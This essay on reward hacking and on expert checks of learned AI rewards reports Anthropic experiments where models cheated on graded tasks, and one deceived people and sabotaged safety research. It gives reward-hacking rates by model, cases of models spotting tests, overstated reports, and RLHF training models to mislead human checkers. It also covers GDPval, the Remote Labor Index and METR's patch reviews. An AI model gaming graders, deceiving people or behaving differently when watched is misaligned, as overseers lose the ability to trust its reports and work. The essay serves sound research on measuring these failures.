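According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported in August 2026 on a test of how far such behaviour spreads. They deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. A program grades tasks of this type, many of which are malformed or impossible, so the reward was again mechanical. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but elsewhere it was no worse than the ordinary version. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to persuade it to escape its controls.

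It did such things only when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The misconduct seems to have depended more on whether the task appeared to be graded than on its subject matter.

An earlier Anthropic experiment found a similar division, but the damage spread further. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a model that learned to cheat in programming environments also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when programming. That model had received hints about how to cheat, which may explain the wider damage, as may other differences between the two experiments.

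If the newer result holds for other models, users will see less misconduct than training logs suggest. That doesn't help training, since every training task is graded and the developer still pays for rollouts that teach the policy nothing useful. It also complicates measurement, because a model may misbehave in a recognisable test in ways it wouldn't during ordinary work.

Learned rewards might affect models' behavior differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes a model's reflexes, such as a clickbait style, from its many-step plans. He suspects that reflexes carry over from training to everyday use, while elaborate cheating stays in graded tasks. In the blog's reading, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman draws a slightly different distinction, between automated graders, which models can hack, and graders that apply a loose rubric, which models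 can only flatter or manipulate. On this view, models treat human users more like the second kind.

Both ideas are conjectures offered without experiments. If they are right, the errors users encounter will come from learned rewards. An agent would be unlikely to attack a client's computer, but it might well submit a confident, polished report that overstates its findings, as Greenblatt complained that current models do.

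### What a wide spread between models can show

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares released models on 17 measures. One is reward hacking across 25 scenarios. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, in *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, gives these rates:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
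| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each of the 25 scenarios counts for 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies repeated attempts or partial scores. Repeated attempts add little information if a model behaves much the same way each time it meets a given scenario. In that case, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 10 points, and chance could explain the difference between Grok and Gemini, but not the difference between either of them and Astra.

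Every leading developer is expanding reinforcement learning, so the low rates are evidence against the idea that large-scale training must produce a model that cheats constantly. Some developers have apparently found ways to prevent this cheating, at least in these scenarios, which fits the optimists' claim that known problems can be solved with effort.

The rates alone don't explain the spread. Astra's developer may have used better rewards, removed faulty tasks, monitored the training or corrected the behaviour afterwards. Released models have also been through safety training, unlike the o3 checkpoints, so a low rate doesn't rule out frequent hacking during the training run. Released models probably learned from both tests and judges, so the rates don't separate hacking caused by mechanical rewards from hacking caused by learned ones.

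A model might also score well by recognizing that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between a grader and users as a test, then sided with the users. They picked that transcript for illustration, so it doesn't show how common this is.

Reward-hacking rates also depend heavily on the tasks. MIRI's report cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. Opus 5.5 is a later model, but its 4.1% rate comes from different scenarios, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much Claude improved. NIST, the US standards agency, says evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes in their own tasks because models may have learned to look for them in training.

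Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes, in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the labs Gray Swan serves, and reports that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These ties don't obviously explain the ranking, since Gray Swan serves the developers of both the best and the worst models, but an independent replication would be useful.

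## What experts find when they grade the work themselves

Most of the experiments so far used a model to assign the gold score, and a policy can fool that model too. Expert grading costs far more, and experts disagree with each other more than one might hope, so tests that rely on it need careful design.

### Testing a judged reward

A developer saves a copy of the policy before training it against the judge, then saves more copies during training. The old and new copies attempt the same fresh tasks, and professionals compare the results in pairs without knowing which copy produced which. The judge compares the same pairs. If the judge picks the new copy's work in 80% of pairs and the professionals pick it in 60%, the judge's result is 30 points above an even split, and the professionals' result confirms 10 of those points.

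The other 20 points needn't all be exploitation, because professionals make mistakes too. Suppose one answer in each pair is really better, and each grader picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two graders then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If the graders agree 71% of the time, each picks the better work about 82% of the time (q ≈ 0.82). Their errors shrink any true lead to about 0.65 of its size (2q − 1), so work that is better in 80% of pairs would win only about 69% of their votes. A 60% result would mean that the new work is better in about 65% of pairs, which confirms half of the judged lead instead of a third. This correction is possible only if the developer reports how often the graders agreed.

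The tasks and their grading criteria must stay out of training, or the policy may only have learned what those tasks reward. The graders shouldn't be the people who wrote the training rubrics, since an expert who forgot something when writing a rubric may overlook it again when grading. Graders should also be given finished work by other professionals without being told, because if they reject a third of it, their rejection of the policy's work is weaker evidence that the work is bad.

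Keeping graders blind is difficult. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, removed model names from the files, but graders could still recognize the models by their habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders may recognize a policy trained against a rubric by the length of its answers alone, since answers in Scale AI's medical experiment nearly tripled in length.

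### How many comparisons it takes

If the new work is no better than the old, it will win about half of the comparisons, give or take some luck. A standard test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% and the chance of missing a real difference to 20%. To detect a true win rate of p, it needs

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.40 and the bottom is 0.05, so n is about 28², or 780 comparisons.

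| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. On GDPval's tasks, an expert took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work, which would cost about $86 at median wages. At that rate, 780 comparisons would take about 1,400 hours and cost about $67,000.

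The comparisons also have to be independent. OpenAI collected nine gradings on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 for each model, but gradings of the same task tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.3, the 1,980 gradings are equivalent to about 580 independent ones, by the same formula that reduced Kohli's nine judges to about two votes. A developer with a fixed budget therefore learns more from grading more tasks than from adding graders to the same tasks.

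Choosing the best of many saved copies can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose ten copies are exactly as good as the original, and experts compare each one with the original 200 times. The luckiest copy will win about 55% of its comparisons by chance. To find out how good the chosen copy is, the developer needs new gradings on fresh tasks.

### GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, including nurses, lawyers and industrial engineers, turned work they had done into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the product a professional delivered. The average task takes a professional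 about seven hours, and a few take weeks.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had experts in the relevant occupation rank unlabelled work from people and models. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one saw a tie and the other picked a winner. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the professional's work 47.6% of the time. Among OpenAI's models, the win rates were 12.5% for GPT-4o, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5.

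Work that lost was often still usable. When other experts looked at a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human version. In about 23% of their ratings, they judged the model's version to be better. In another 29%, they judged it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they rated it catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

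Judging work on these tasks still took about a quarter as long as producing it (109 minutes against 404), which limits how much time a model can save its user. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a professional. But if the professional reviews each attempt and redoes the ones that fall short, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model.

The team also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the automatic grader achieved roughly three-quarters of the experts' agreement above chance. It agreed with experts less when grading OpenAI's more capable models, which makes it less useful for measuring the company's progress. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert graders. The experiment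 at Meta and Yale showed that a judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts what happens when a policy trains against that judge.

The GDPval paper reports gains from more reasoning and from better instructions, but it doesn't report training a model to do better on the test. A prompt telling GPT-5 to inspect its documents before submitting them removed the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDF files, and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. A fair test of a trained model should therefore give the model from before training good instructions too, or training may get credit for an improvement that a prompt could have produced.

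### Who gave the later scores

Experts graded GPT-5.2 as well. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it had beaten or tied professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons.

More recent figures that carry the GDPval name are of a different kind. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the test by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,748, its predecessor GPT-5.5 scores 1,494, and Claude Fable 5 scores 1,760. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, these are Elo ratings based on blind comparisons of pairs of answers. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a model beats one rated d points lower is

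1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 254 points means Sol should beat GPT-5.5 about 81% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't translate into a win rate against professionals, because the ratings compare models only with each other. They also don't come from the experts OpenAI recruited. Unless people in the relevant occupations made the comparisons, the ratings belong with the model-graded evidence.

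OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes targeted training for professional work, including training the model to leave out information the task doesn't need. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on GDPval-AA, which corresponds to winning about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort, compared with 45 for Sol. It may have scored lower because its work was less thorough, or because it wrote more concisely and the grader gives higher scores to more complete answers. A GDPval win rate judged by professionals would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI's results for Astra don't include one.

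### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether a client would accept an agent's work. Most of its 240 projects come from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, video production and game development. An agent receives the brief and input files, and its result is compared with what the freelancer delivered.

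The team first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy the individual items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They replaced the rubrics with an overall verdict. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on five and GPT-5 on four, so the ranking depends on one or two projects. Developers have since released several generations of models, so today's rates may differ.

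The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work without looking at it would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The team did recheck every accepted project to remove mistaken approvals. When evaluators judged which of two agents had done better, with a tie allowed, agreement fell to 56.9%, compared with 33% expected by chance. A developer comparing two copies of a policy would need this second kind of judgment.

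### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional to do the work | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Average time to grade it | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5's score in 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The acceptance standard does not seem to explain the low score, because both tests compare the model's work with a professional's. GPT-5's GDPval score would have been higher if the work only had to be usable. If the model lost about 61% of comparisons and experts considered 29% of those losses unfit for use, only about 18% of its work was unfit.

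The two tests differ more in their projects. GDPval projects typically produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle relatively well. Many Remote Labor Index projects, such as animations and 3D models, require an agent to look at or listen to what it has made. Agents submitted eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and drawings of a house that changed from one view to the next. About 18% of their submissions included corrupted files. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data visualizations, so the two tests' results agree more where they cover similar work.

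Task length probably matters too. On GDPval, models' win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. A longer project gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that a client wouldn't accept.

Someone testing a learned reward could draw opposite conclusions from the two tests about the same training run. Better-organized reports might raise a policy's GDPval score by ten points without making any more of its freelance projects acceptable. Neither test covers work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving GPT-5 to work out the missing context, experts rated its work lower.

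### Two research papers

Research is harder to grade, because few people know enough about a narrow question to judge an answer to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers had just spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

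They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they used small or artificial datasets, abandoned the ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. One reviewer called the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, an error a program could have caught.

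Throughout the project, a separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a judge that recognizes bad research could be used in reinforcement learning to reward better research. But they add that because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognizes quality or just rejects everything.

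The AI reviews listed the fatal flaws next to many minor ones, and the agents treated all of them as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. A reward that counted resolved objections would encourage that response. One of the outside AI tools was also much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited its recommendations in their final reports. Training a policy against that tool might have done little to improve the policy's research.

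The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. One experiment produced similar failures when repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so the agents' failures here came from poor research judgment rather than cheating.

Few research systems have any comparable check. *Autonomous Research Agents* covers nine systems that run a full cycle of experiments by themselves, and seven of them only repeat experiments mechanically. Only one of the nine had an internal check that was validated externally, and it predates language-model agents. The survey also cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

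### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

Software offers a useful comparison because code can be graded both by automated tests and by maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Nearly all had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

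They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counts 68% approval as a full score, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

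The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular fix may reject a different fix that works equally well. This was uncommon in METR's sample, where only one of 27 issues had a patch that failed the tests but was approved by maintainers.

The reward here is mechanical, and METR compared released models, not copies from a single training run. But the study shows how a proxy and expert approval changed over time. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, as pessimists about rewards would predict. The evidence is weak, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

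The models each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 harder tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the newer study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

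### Experts before and after training

Very few studies train a policy on a judged reward and then have professionals compare its work from before and after that training. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the research papers all measure finished systems whose developers changed many things at once, so a rise in scores could come from better rewards, more computing power or better pretraining.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues came close to the right design. They trained summarization policies against a reward model to different degrees and had paid labellers compare the results. With more training, the labellers' approval rose and then fell, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. This is the overoptimization curve with human judgments as the gold score. However, the labellers weren't professional editors, and a short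 summary is much easier to check than a research report.

Recent work on rubrics usually doesn't have experts compare a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The human readers in *RARE* were students, not scriptwriters, and they compared two trained policies with each other, not with the policy before training. The Qwen Team had people grade web pages from before and after training, but the gain they found came from using its judge to select fine-tuning examples, not from reinforcement learning. No clinician compared the answers in Scale AI's medical experiments.

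GDPval contains a small part of the missing experiment. OpenAI had GPT-5 write four versions of its work and a GPT-5 judge pick one. Human graders then assessed the results. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, picking one of four shifts the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.64, so even a poor judge would have had little chance to do harm. OpenAI made other changes to improve GPT-5's set-up at the same time and didn't report the judge's effect separately.

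Cost doesn't fully explain the gap in the literature. A study that compared five copies from each of two training runs with the original policy, at 780 comparisons per copy, would need 7,800 comparisons. At GDPval's rates, they would take about 14,000 hours and cost about $670,000, a lot for a university but modest for a large AI company. Comparing medical answers, at ten minutes per comparison, would take only 1,300 hours.

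### How experts go wrong

Experts can disagree even when they take their time. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and a second round would have rejected about half of those accepted. A developer who submits many AI-written papers and announces only the acceptances can therefore look successful by luck. Results from expert checks need to cover every piece of work submitted, including the failures.

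Hurried graders may catch only the obvious problems. The Remote Labor Index gives evaluators at most 20 minutes to grade work that took a freelancer 29 hours on average. This was enough in 2025, when many failures were visible as soon as somebody opened the file. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less as agents improve, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Grading would then become more expensive as the work improves, with costs rising fastest for the long projects that developers most want to train on.

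Training can also make experts more likely to make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards meant to reflect human approval, then asked people to check the answers within a few minutes. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, so the researchers could tell which answers were right. Training did not make the models more accurate, but people approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programming problems.

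Those models are old and the checks were brief, so the effect may differ in size for professionals who spend two hours on a report. But training against a judge that learned from hurried human verdicts could lead a policy to exploit the habits of hurried people, and expert graders might share some of those habits. The judge's score and the experts' approval would then rise together without the work improving.

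Developers can test for this by planting known errors in some of the work and counting how many the graders find, or by giving a second group much more time to check a sample. They should also keep at least one group of graders whose verdicts never enter training. Expert comparisons are valuable training data, so developers will be tempted to train on all of them, but any comparison used in training is no longer an independent test.
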